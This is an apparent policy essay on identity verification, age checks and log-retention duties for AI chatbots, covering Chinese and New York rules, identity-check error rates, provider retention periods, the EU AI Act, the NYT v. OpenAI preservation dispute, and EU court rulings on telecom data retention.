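The rule that applies most directly to AI is Article 9 of China's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services*, which took effect in January 2023. "Deep synthesis" covers software that generates text, images, audio or video. Providers must authenticate users through a mobile phone number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the national online identity service. They may not offer "information publication services" to unauthenticated users. That wording clearly covers posting generated content to the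 public, but it is less clear whether it covers private conversations with a chatbot.

In April 2023, regulators drafted a broader rule that would have required all generative AI providers to collect users' real identities. The final *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, dropped that requirement and instead required a service agreement with registered users. The earlier laws still applied, so this change did not make users anonymous.

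A phone number is enough to identify a chatbot user in China because carriers must register buyers of SIM cards under their real names and, since December 2019, scan their faces. The AI company holds the phone number, the carrier holds the identity, and the authorities can connect the two. Users sign up by entering a code from a text message, which is much easier than scanning a document, and the AI company has no passport images to lose. The system also makes almost every account traceable, including those of people who have given no cause for suspicion.

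### Proving age without proving identity

Applying a law that protects children requires knowing whether a user is over 18, but not the user's name. A passport proves both, so a company that checks age by scanning passports learns far more than it needs. An outside checker could examine the document and tell the company only that the user is over 18, and cryptographic credentials could reveal even less. Software can also estimate age from a face, but imprecisely. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's 2024 evaluation of age estimation, the best algorithm was wrong by about three years on average on one large set of visa photos. Such a system could easily estimate a 20-year-old's age as 17, and the user would then have to produce a document anyway.

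Many state legislators have taken up age checks for chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. One of them, Michigan's SB 760, includes age assurance and has passed one chamber.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed one of the broadest such laws on October 28, 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) applies to "companion" chatbots, but its definition includes any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives ongoing, adaptive responses. General-purpose chatbots appear to fit that definition. The law exempts tools for a business's internal use, and customer-service, research or technical assistants that cannot discuss anything else.

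The law lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature. Some are plainly dangerous, such as encouraging self-harm. Others are common in modern chatbots, such as flattering the user, presenting something as the chatbot's own opinion, or using health or personal information the user supplied in an earlier session.

Section 1801 allows an operator to provide any of these features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is not one. The second condition means that adults must have their age checked too. If a 50-year-old in Albany wants a chatbot to remember last week's conversation about back pain, the operator must first check the user's age or leave the feature off. An operator could avoid checks entirely by giving everyone the version designed for children.

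The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo on an earlier version of the bill, that these two standards conflict, because the definition of a covered minor depends on actual knowledge while Section 1801 effectively requires checks on all users. It was right about the reach of the checks, and the final text keeps both provisions, but it is less clear that they conflict. An operator that knows nothing about a user's age satisfies the first condition but not the second, so it still has to check. Supporters see this as necessary. In the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*, James Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media says that three in four teenagers use AI companions and that no one under 18 should use unsafe ones. Those teenagers could easily evade a law that accepted any claim to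 be an adult.

New York limits what an age check can demand. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, Section 1804 requires operators to offer more than one method, at least one of which must either work without government ID or keep the user anonymous to the operator. A user's own statement of age is enough only if they say they are a minor. Operators may use the information only for the age check, and must delete it immediately after the attempt unless state or federal law requires them to keep it. A future identification or retention mandate could therefore override the deletion rule without a change to the New York law.

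The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, with civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. These penalties give operators a strong incentive to choose strict checks, even if those turn away more adults.

### How many people a check would shut out

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If a mandate required it to check all of them and it wrongly rejected 1 percent, it would shut out 12 million people. No law or company has required document scans on that scale. If one user in 100,000 were malicious, there would be 12,000 malicious users. No identity check can stop all of them, but one that did would still reject 1,000 legitimate users for each malicious user it stopped.

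Errors can also accumulate across checks. If the document scan, liveness test and face match each wrongly rejected 1 percent of 1.2 billion users independently, about 3 percent, or 36 million people, would fail at least one. A second attempt helps when the cause is temporary, such as a blurred photo. If the overall error rate were 1 percent and failures were unrelated between attempts, one retry would cut the number of people wrongly rejected from 12 million to 120,000. But someone with an old photo or a damaged card will probably fail again for the same reason.

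The share of genuine users rejected may be higher than one percent. Fatima and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics*, tested five commercial products on 3,991 people. One product treated all groups about equally but rejected 10.5 percent of genuine users, with a margin of error of 4.5 percentage points. At that rate, checks on 1.2 billion people would reject 126 million. Another product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often than others.

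Face-matching algorithms make more errors for some groups than for others. *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, examined 189 algorithms. False matches, which let in an impostor, were often 10 to 100 times more common for some groups than for others, with high rates for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa. False rejections, which shut out a genuine user, usually varied by a factor of less than three. The best algorithms have improved since 2019. The difference in false rejections is the one that matters for exclusion, and though smaller, it can still have a large effect. Suppose a check wrongly rejected 1 percent of a billion users and 3 percent of another 200 million. The second group would be a sixth of all users but more than a third of those rejected (6 million of 16 million).

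Some people cannot start the check because they have no ID. The World Bank estimated in 2023 that about 850 million people had no official identification, many of them children in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The problem is milder in richer countries, though Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse expired documents. A 2021 survey for the UK Cabinet Office found that 98 percent of eligible voters in Great Britain had some form of photo ID, but only 91 percent had one that was in date and still looked like them.

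Some developers have complained on OpenAI's developer forum about being rejected in identity checks, but their posts don't establish how often this happens. In *Organization verification "Identity rejected" after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reports completing the ID scan and selfie, then finding the application rejected with no way to retry. In *"Organization could not be verified"*, one user with a valid ID and a slightly old photo was locked out after two attempts. Another user in that thread passed verification by inviting an alternative account into the organization and verifying that one.

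The number of people a check shuts out depends heavily on how many have to take it. At a 1 percent error rate, a vetting program with 100,000 applicants would wrongly reject 1,000 people, most of whom could still use the ordinary model. At the same rate, a universal document check would wrongly reject 12 million, who might lose access altogether. New York's law falls between these cases, because an adult who fails or declines the check could still use a chatbot without the restricted features.

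## Duties to keep records of AI use

A provider can use an identity check to establish who opened an account, but it needs a log to find out what that person did with the model. The log helps only if the provider recorded the right information and still has it.

### What an AI service can record

Every request to a model generates metadata, partly because providers charge by the token. Ansari found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all count the tokens a model reads, writes and uses to reason before answering each request. They also link requests to an account, and most can report which region handled them. These records don't reveal the subject of a conversation, but they can hint at it. For example, 4,000 evenly spaced requests in one night probably came from a program.

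The content log holds prompts, answers and uploaded files, and can also hold any web pages or documents the model retrieved. Many services also run safety classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of misuse or distress. These scores can be as sensitive as the messages themselves, since a high self-harm score stored with a user's name, for example, is a guess about that person's health.

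When a model is used as an agent, the records also include its actions. An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. The model has to read the result of each call before choosing the next one, so everything the agent looks at passes through the model.

If an airline cancels a flight and the passenger asks a chatbot what to do, the log contains a question and some advice. If the passenger instead tells an agent to rebook the trip, the log may contain the booking email, a week of calendar entries with colleagues' names, the hotel's messages, the airline's web pages and the payment step. The passenger typed one sentence, but most of the log is other material, some of it written by people who have no account with the provider and no way to delete anything.

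Agent logs also show what happened, not just what someone asked about. A chat log might show that a user asked how to break into a server, while an agent log could show whether the agent got in. That makes agent logs more useful to investigators, provided the records are genuine. Some providers authenticate tool calls and agent traces, according to Ansari, but none offers a version outsiders can verify, so a court would have to trust the provider's copy.

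### How long providers keep it

During the lawsuit described below, OpenAI's chief operating officer wrote in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* that the company usually deletes content from its systems within 30 days (Lightcap, 2025). For chats, the 30 days start when the user deletes them. Ansari's survey of company documents from May 2026 covers abuse monitoring for businesses. The retention periods below for Anthropic and for Google's consumer services come from policies the two companies published in 2025. Vertex AI is Google's cloud service for businesses that build on AI models.

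| Provider | Consumer chats | Business and API content | Flagged content and abuse monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | API logs up to 30 days; large business and university customers set their own period | API abuse logs 30 days by default; longer where law or security requires |
| Anthropic | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | API content up to 30 days | Up to two years for text, seven years for classifier scores |
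| Google | 18 months by default; up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen | Vertex AI customers can log requests to their own database | Vertex AI 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models |

OpenAI and Anthropic keep a consumer's chat history until the consumer deletes it. A law requiring one year of retention would therefore change little for people who never delete anything. It would mainly affect chats that users delete, temporary chats that never enter the history, and business requests that the companies now delete after 30 days. People delete chats for many reasons, including embarrassment, a duty of confidentiality and a wish to hide a crime, and a retention mandate would apply whatever the reason.

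Besides zero data retention, OpenAI offers a middle option, which requires approval and keeps customer content out of the abuse logs. A record may still exist under either arrangement. A law firm using an API, for example, can save every exchange on its own servers, and professional rules may require it to. An investigator would then have to know which firm to ask for the record.

### The EU AI Act's event logs

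The EU's AI Act already requires logs, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or identify people from their faces at a distance, and those used as safety components in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone could misuse it.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that the logs help to identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on sale, and oversee it in use. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organization that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national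 law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Authorities can ask the provider for access to the logs. Violators can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies.

An amendment adopted as part of the EU's "Digital Omnibus" package postponed the start of the duties from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

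An event log can contain much less information than a transcript. For a hiring tool, it might leave out the CVs and record only that version 3.2 scored application 5518 at 41 out of 100 at 10:14, and that a recruiter overruled the score at 10:20. An auditor could match the application numbers in thousands of such entries with the employer's files to find out whether the tool began to score women lower after an update.

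The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. If a camera system compares 10,000 faces with a watch list and finds two matches, it need only log the two faces that matched.

Event logs are harder to separate from content logs when the risk lies in the words themselves. If an AI system interviews job candidates by chat and then rejects them, a log of times and scores may not show that it asked one of them about pregnancy. Article 12 requires logging of events relevant to identifying risks, so a cautious provider might keep the whole interview. That would be a content log, but it would cover only people using one high-risk system.

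### Audit and liability clauses in American state bills

State legislators have paid more attention to limiting what chatbot companies do with conversations than to requiring companies to keep them. The Future of Privacy Forum's tracker of 2026 bills has a column for independent audits and another for limits on collecting or sharing data, but none for a duty to keep conversations. It lists Michigan's SB 760 as limiting collection or sharing but not requiring an independent audit.

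Audit powers can still affect what companies store. A chatbot licensing bill before the North Carolina General Assembly would let state officials inspect a licensed chatbot's source code, test its responses and audit its "data collection, use, and retention". An inspector could fault a company for keeping too much data as well as too little. A company that expects inspections has good reason to keep enough records to show what its chatbot did, even if the bill does not explicitly require it.

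Liability creates a similar incentive. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, supports New Jersey's A5607 and argues in *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* that chatbot companies won't put safety before profit without a strong liability structure. A company sued over an old conversation would want the transcript, and so would the family suing it. A bill that a privacy group supports could therefore lengthen retention by increasing liability, even without a retention clause. It could also shorten retention, since a company may prefer to have no damaging transcripts to hand over.

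The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) is a template from EPIC and other groups, with bracketed blanks for legislators to fill in with local details. Any wording it has on records could therefore spread beyond one state.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

A copyright lawsuit, rather than a statute, led to the closest thing yet to general retention of chatbot conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organizations later joined, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). The parties dispute how often ChatGPT repeats the plaintiffs' articles to users. The best evidence is in users' conversations, some of which OpenAI was deleting.

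In January 2025 the news organizations asked the court to make OpenAI preserve its output logs, including those that contained their content. OpenAI answered that it had no technology for saving only the conversations that referred to the plaintiffs' work. If a company can't pick out the relevant conversations, a court that wants to preserve them has to order the company to keep all its conversations.

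On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, ordered OpenAI to keep, in separate storage, all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on. She wanted to find out whether deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). Preservation orders usually protect specified records that already exist. This one also covered conversations that users had yet to write, and almost none of those users had anything to do with the lawsuit.

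The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and to API customers without a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI had nothing to save for customers who had such an agreement. The judge clarified at a hearing on May 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise was exempt, and Lightcap lists ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities, as exempt too. The burden therefore fell mainly on consumers and small businesses, while large organizations could keep their usual deletion schedules. A statute with similar exemptions would give anyone who wanted privacy a reason to buy an exempt plan.

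OpenAI objected that the order was far too broad, made it break its promises to users and rested on speculation that deleted chats might help the plaintiffs. In a May 23 brief, it called the order an "unprecedented" privacy violation that set a "dangerous precedent", according to Law360's *OpenAI* (2025). Judge Wang had already refused to reconsider the order, so OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected its objections at a hearing on June 26. The order also created a problem under European data protection law, which does not accept an American legal duty as grounds for keeping personal data. When asked whether the order violated that law, Lightcap said only that OpenAI was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the demand did not meet its privacy standards.

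On October 9, 2025, Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that let OpenAI resume ordinary deletion from September 26. The preservation duty had lasted 136 days. OpenAI says it fought the demand and restored users' control of their chats, though it restored control only over new chats. It had lost its appeal to Judge Stein, and no appeals court decided whether an order this broad was lawful, so another litigant can ask for one.

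After the duty ended, OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already stored, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and to keep preserving output from certain agreed accounts. In October 2025 Lightcap said the remaining material was user data from April to September 2025. It probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in the middle of that month were still in the 30-day deletion queue when the order arrived. A small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and OpenAI said it would not give it to the Times or the court at that time. A chat that an American user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone in July, could therefore still have been on OpenAI's servers months later.

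### From saved logs to produced logs

While OpenAI was contesting the preservation order, the parties also argued over how many conversations it should hand over. The Times first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. The news organizations later asked for a sample of 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI offered 20 million and said that anonymizing them would take about 12 weeks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025). The requested period ended almost six months before the preservation order, so the order helped with this sample only by protecting older chats that users would otherwise have deleted.

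OpenAI then resisted producing the whole sample. It argued that 99.99 percent of the 20 million conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 that did. In a letter to the court, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the earlier rulings had concerned preserving conversations, and that producing them was a new question. That distinction is sound, and the Convention on Cybercrime also separates the duty to preserve from the duty to disclose. The plaintiffs called the privacy argument "simply a pretext" in their own letter (News Plaintiffs, 2025). They also cited another copyright case, in which Anthropic had offered 5 million pairs of prompts and answers without filtering them for relevance. OpenAI replied that the judge in that case had never had to decide whether such a filter was necessary.

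In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the logs, reasoning that even those without the plaintiffs' articles could bear on its fair use defense. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards she considered sufficient to protect privacy: reducing the number of logs from tens of billions to 20 million, removing identifying details, and limiting the parties' use of the material through a protective order. Judge Stein upheld the decision on January 5, 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

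Judge Stein also found that the users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls are secretly wiretapped, because the users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. By that reasoning, routine retention weakens the case against disclosure. A retention mandate would make long storage routine for every provider, and civil litigants as well as the police could obtain the stored conversations.

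OpenAI used an AI tool to remove identifying details from the sample, and the version it produced in December 2025 had more than 19 billion redactions, an average of about 950 per conversation. Judge Wang called the result "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions on January 22, 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. Nobody can check 20 million conversations by hand to make sure the redactions protect users without destroying the evidence. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

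The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the original order. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI took no steps to comply and kept deleting logs, including more than a million that belonged in the 20 million sample. They say OpenAI replaced these logs, and another 731,402 lost to a processing error, with other conversations. These allegations seem to contradict Lightcap's statement in June 2025 that OpenAI was storing the covered content in a separate secure system. Judge Wang said in February 2026 that there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied. OpenAI answered in August that the plaintiffs were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

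The motion's most important allegation for retention policy is that OpenAI already had tools for finding News Plaintiffs' articles in conversations, although it had told the court that it would need to build a custom system to look for particular content in its logs. News Plaintiffs also say that by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations with the identifying details removed. If they are right, the court might have been able to issue a much narrower order in 2025, one that kept the relevant conversations and let everyone else's expire. The court would have had to learn this from OpenAI, which had little reason to volunteer it. A regulator enforcing a retention law would have the same difficulty, since only the provider knows what its systems can do.

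In early November 2026, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling on the copyright claims, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

### What it costs to keep everything

Storing the text is cheap. If a large chatbot handles 3 billion exchanges a day, and each prompt and its answer together take up 10 kilobytes, the logs grow by 30 terabytes a day, or about 11 petabytes a year. At an illustrative cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, holding a full year of logs would cost about $2.6 million annually. Keeping three copies, in case of failure, would cost about $8 million a year, which is less than a cent per user for a chatbot with 1.2 billion users.

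Ten kilobytes per exchange is a reasonable allowance for text. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT logs often exceed 5,000 words, or roughly 30 kilobytes, but a log can contain many exchanges. If one exchange in a hundred also included a 5-megabyte photo, the yearly volume would rise from 11 petabytes to about 66, and the price of storing a single copy to about $16 million. Agents that read whole folders could raise both figures further. A company of OpenAI's size could pay these sums, so storage cost is a weak argument against a mandate.

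Searching logs takes more work than storing them. News Plaintiffs say OpenAI keeps logs in searchable tables for 30 days, then deletes them or compresses them for long-term storage. Someone has to retrieve and unpack compressed logs before searching them. OpenAI estimated that it would need 12 weeks to prepare 20 million conversations for disclosure, which gives a rough idea of the work. If a conversation averages five exchanges, one day's 3 billion exchanges make 600 million conversations, 30 times that sample. At the same pace, preparing them would take about seven years. More machines would shorten that, and the plaintiffs dispute that OpenAI needed so long, but no provider could routinely prepare its whole archive this way.

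A provider could instead keep every log uncompressed and indexed by name, date and subject. An investigator could then search the logs in seconds, but so could an intruder. The archive would need encryption, strict limits on staff access and a record of every search. OpenAI could confine its 2025 archive to a small team because hardly anyone was meant to open it. Many more people would need access to a permanent archive used to answer requests every day.

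Legal demands are probably the largest cost. The provider has to confirm that each demand is valid, find the right account, remove other people's details and sometimes go to court. If one user in 100,000 became the subject of a demand each year, a provider with 1.2 billion users would receive 12,000 demands. At ten hours each and $100 an hour, they would cost $12 million, more than four times the price of storing one copy of the text. A contested case costs far more. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on evidence in the news organizations' lawsuit, so this dispute alone may have cost as much as a year of storage.

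These costs burden small companies most. A provider with a thousandth of the traffic would pay about $2,600 a year to store its text, but it would still need a secure archive, a lawyer, and someone on call to meet the EU's eight-hour deadline for emergency production orders.

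## European court rulings on telecom data retention

From 2006 to 2014, the EU had a general retention mandate for phone and internet companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in Luxembourg struck it down in 2014, but member states have kept writing national versions, and the Court has kept ruling on them. In these judgments, the Court has explained in detail what a government may make companies record about people it does not suspect of anything.

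### What the 2006 Directive required

A 2002 EU privacy directive requires phone and internet companies to erase or anonymize traffic data once they no longer need it to carry or bill for a communication. Article 15 lets member states make exceptions for purposes such as national security and fighting crime, if each exception is necessary and proportionate. Several states used Article 15 to require retention, but their rules differed. After the bombings in Madrid in 2004 and London in 2005, EU governments wanted a common rule.

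The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/24/EC* (2006) required every member state to make companies keep communications metadata for between six months and two years, with each state choosing the period. Ireland and Slovakia voted against it, according to the European Parliament's *Electronic communications* (2006). States could delay applying the rules to internet data until March 2009, and the European Audiovisual Observatory reports that 16 did.

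For each call or text message, a company had to keep both parties' numbers, the subscribers' names and addresses, and the date and time. For mobile phones, it also had to keep identifiers for the handsets and SIM cards, and the cell in which the call began. It had to keep data on unanswered calls only if it already stored that data. For internet access, it had to keep log-in and log-off times and the customer's network address. The duty covered only data that companies generated or processed anyway. Companies could not keep content under the Directive, and content included the web pages a customer looked at.

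Someone who makes or receives 20 calls and texts a day generates 14,600 records in two years, each with a time and the other person's number, and many with a location. A single call to a cancer clinic reveals little, but six in a month, followed by calls to relatives and to a lawyer who drafts wills, reveal a good deal, even if no one recorded the conversations.

### Germany's Constitutional Court in 2010

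Germany implemented the Directive with a law that required companies to retain data for six months. Nearly 35,000 people challenged the law, and on March 2, 2010, the Federal Constitutional Court struck it down and ordered companies to delete the data they had stored.

The German judges thought general retention for six months could be constitutional, partly because private companies would hold the data and the authorities would see only what they requested in a particular case. But they warned that the state must not record everything its citizens do, and that each retention law leaves less room for the next one.

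The judges rejected the law because its safeguards were too weak. It set no demanding security standards, allowed the authorities to use the data for too many purposes, and gave the people affected too little notice and legal protection. The judges objected less to the authorities asking a company which customer had used a particular IP address, since this would reveal a name and not a history of calls. The CJEU later drew a similar distinction.

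### The proportionality test in Digital Rights Ireland

Two cases brought the Directive itself before the CJEU. In Ireland, the campaign group Digital Rights Ireland had sued the government. In Austria, the government of the province of Carinthia and more than 11,000 people had challenged the national law. The Court tested the Directive against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, mainly the rights to private life (Article 7) and the protection of personal data (Article 8).

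A court applying the proportionality test must first decide whether the measure interferes with a right, and how seriously. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the CJEU held that a measure can interfere with a right even if the data are not sensitive and nobody has been inconvenienced. It treated storing the records and giving the authorities access to them as separate interferences. The Court called the interference particularly serious because the records could reveal people's habits, movements and relationships, and because people who are not told about the use of their data may feel that they are under constant surveillance.

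Even a serious interference can be lawful if it meets the conditions in Article 52 of the Charter. The measure must:

1. Have a basis in law.
2. Leave the essence of the right intact. The Directive met this condition because it did not let anyone learn the content of communications.
3. Pursue an aim of general interest. Fighting serious crime and terrorism is such an aim.
4. Be suitable, meaning capable of helping to achieve the aim. The Court accepted that the records gave investigators additional opportunities to solve serious crimes.
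5. Be strictly necessary, meaning that it goes no further than the aim requires. The Directive failed here.

Later judgments also weigh the two sides explicitly: the more serious the interference, the more important the aim must be.

Suitability is easy to show. Some of the Austrian applicants and the Portuguese government pointed out that people could use anonymous services or ones the Directive did not cover. The Court replied that this limited what retention could achieve but did not make it unsuitable. A government therefore need not show that a mandate will catch everyone it targets, or even most of them.

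Strict necessity is much harder to show. The Directive covered practically the entire European population, including people with no connection to crime and those bound by professional secrecy, such as lawyers. It did not limit retention to data from a period, place or group of people linked to a threat. It left each state to define "serious crime" and did not require a court or independent body to approve access. It set the same minimum retention period for every kind of data, however useful. Companies could consider cost when deciding how well to protect the records, and could store them outside the EU, where no EU authority could fully supervise them.

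On April 8, 2014, the Court declared the Directive invalid, but it listed so many faults that governments could disagree about which ones mattered. If the breadth of the retention was enough to make the Directive invalid, no general mandate could be lawful. But if the Court had objected to the combination of breadth and weak safeguards, a state could still require everyone's records to be kept, provided it wrote stricter rules on access and security, much as the German court had suggested.

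### Tele2 and Watson

The Swedish company Tele2 interpreted the ruling broadly and told its regulator the next day that it would stop retaining data. The regulator ordered it to resume. In Britain, politicians including the member of parliament Tom Watson challenged a 2014 retention law. An Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, suggested that general retention could be lawful with strict enough safeguards.

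On December 21, 2016, the CJEU held that EU law prohibits general and indiscriminate retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime, even serious crime. It reasoned mainly that the 2002 directive is structured to make confidentiality the rule and retention the exception, whereas a law that covers all users all the time makes retention the rule.

The Court also wrote that a profile built from metadata is "no less sensitive" than the content of communications. This is in tension with its view that metadata retention leaves the essence of privacy intact because it excludes content. The two statements can be reconciled, since a profile can be as revealing as a conversation without being the same intrusion, but they make storing content harder to defend legally than anything the Court had been asked to review.

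As an alternative, the Court allowed targeted retention. A state could require companies to keep the records of people with at least an indirect link to serious crime, or of people in areas where objective evidence showed a high risk of it. The Court also ruled that, as a rule, the police can see the records only of people they suspect of involvement in a serious crime, and only after a court or an independent body has approved a reasoned request, except in an emergency. In terrorism cases, the police can sometimes obtain other people's records if there is evidence that the data would help.

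### The exceptions of 2020

After the 2016 ruling, several governments feared they had lost a tool they needed for national security and criminal investigations, according to the CJEU's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020). Some argued that the 2002 directive did not apply to national security, because the EU treaties leave it to the member states. The Court rejected that argument in French, Belgian and British cases, holding that a law that makes companies process data falls under the directive, whatever the state wants the data for.

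But on October 6, 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, named after a French digital rights group, the CJEU also gave governments several exceptions.

A state facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" can order companies to retain everyone's traffic and location data. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, but the state can renew it while the threat continues. The Court reasoned that the threat itself establishes a link, otherwise missing, between everyone's data and the aim of protecting national security.

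To fight serious crime, a state can require companies to keep the source IP address of each connection for a limited period. An address mostly identifies the customer who used it and does not by itself reveal whom that customer contacted. The Court still considered this retention a serious interference, because someone could use the addresses to track a person's activity across the internet.

Governments can require companies to keep customers' civil identity data (names and contact details) with no specific time limit, to help investigate any crime, however minor. The Court did not consider this a serious interference, because a list of customers contains no information about their communications. This exception is the closest match to a KYC duty.

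After a serious crime, the authorities can order expedited retention, the equivalent of a preservation order under the Convention on Cybercrime, which the Court cited. The order can cover people who are not suspects, such as the victim's friends and colleagues, or everyone who was near the crime scene.

The Court continued to allow targeted retention and gave airports, stations and areas with a lot of serious crime as examples of suitable places. It also ruled that using software to screen all users' metadata for signs of terrorism counts as general processing, so a state can order it only during the kind of threat that would justify general retention.

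The prohibition also extends beyond telecoms. Applying the General Data Protection Regulation, the Court held that states may not require internet access and hosting companies to retain, generally and indiscriminately, personal data relating to those services.

A commentary excerpted by Statewatch, a civil liberties group, called the ruling a major step back and went too far in arguing that the national security exception implicitly overruled the earlier case law. General retention of traffic and location data for fighting crime remained unlawful. But the exception depended on governments treating a serious threat as temporary. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), who work for the digital rights groups EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, write in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* that retention for national security has in practice become permanent in France and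 Denmark.

The Court tried to stop such records from becoming a general police archive. If a state justifies retention by a threat to national security, it cannot use the data to prosecute ordinary offences. In April 2022, in a case brought by an Irishman convicted of murder, the Court held that the police cannot use the data to investigate serious crime either.

National law determines whether a criminal court can admit unlawfully retained data as evidence, but the court must disregard that evidence if the defendant cannot comment on it effectively. Irish courts later upheld the murder conviction, even though it rested partly on data kept under an unlawful retention law.

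### SpaceNet and the ten-week law

Germany had meanwhile passed a much milder law than the Directive. According to Vumetric's *Look who's fallen foul of Europe's data retention rules. France and Germany* (2022), companies had to keep traffic data for ten weeks and location data for four. The law left out email and had stricter rules on security and access. SpaceNet and Telekom Deutschland challenged it, and the German authorities had not enforced it since 2017.

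Germany argued that less data, shorter periods and better protection made this a different kind of measure. The Court was not persuaded, because even the reduced data is more than enough to find out where a person sleeps, works and worships. At 20 calls and texts a day, ten weeks produce 1,400 records, and four weeks produce up to 560 with a location, compared with 14,600 records under the Directive.

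On September 20, 2022, the CJEU held that data kept for even these periods allowed very precise conclusions about people's private lives. As the law firm Wiggin explains, the Court also treated storage and access as separate interferences that each need their own justification. Strict access rules therefore cannot make up for excessive retention. The German judges of 2010 had thought such safeguards could make general retention acceptable, but the CJEU ruled that they cannot when the purpose is fighting crime.

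The German law exempted certain counseling services but not lawyers, doctors or journalists, whose clients and sources would still have appeared in the records. A legislature could widen the exemption, but companies would then need more information about their customers to know which professionals to exclude from their records.

### Network addresses after 2024

The next French case involved much less serious offences. Hadopi, a public authority, sent warnings to people who shared films and music illegally. Agents for copyright holders collected the IP addresses of people sharing files and passed them to Hadopi, which then asked internet providers for the customers' names. Under the 2020 ruling, providers could be required to keep IP addresses only to combat serious crime, protect national security or prevent serious threats to public security, and illegal film sharing did not fall under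 any of these purposes.

eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases* reports that four associations asked the French courts to annul the decree behind Hadopi's system. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General in the case, proposed allowing retention and access where an address is the only means of investigation, according to Agence Europe's *According to Advocate General Szpunar, administrative authority's access to identity data*. Otherwise, Szpunar argued, many online offences would go unpunished.

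On April 30, 2024, the Court mostly agreed with him in *La Quadrature du Net II*. According to IEU Monitoring's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-470/21* (2024), states can now require general retention of network addresses to fight any kind of crime, provided the arrangement does not allow precise conclusions about anyone's private life. In 2020 the Court had called the retention of addresses a serious interference, but it now held that the seriousness depends on how the company stores them.

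The key requirement is that a provider maintain a "genuinely watertight separation" between network addresses, customers' identities, and other traffic and location data. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) describes the single exception, which lets a provider connect an address to an identity.

Suppose an agent sees someone sharing a film from a particular IP address at 9:04 p.m. The provider looks up which account had that address at that moment, finds the customer's name in a separate database, and gives it to Hadopi. Nobody should be able to start with the name and assemble a history of that customer's movements and contacts. A public authority other than the one requesting the data must regularly check that the separation works.

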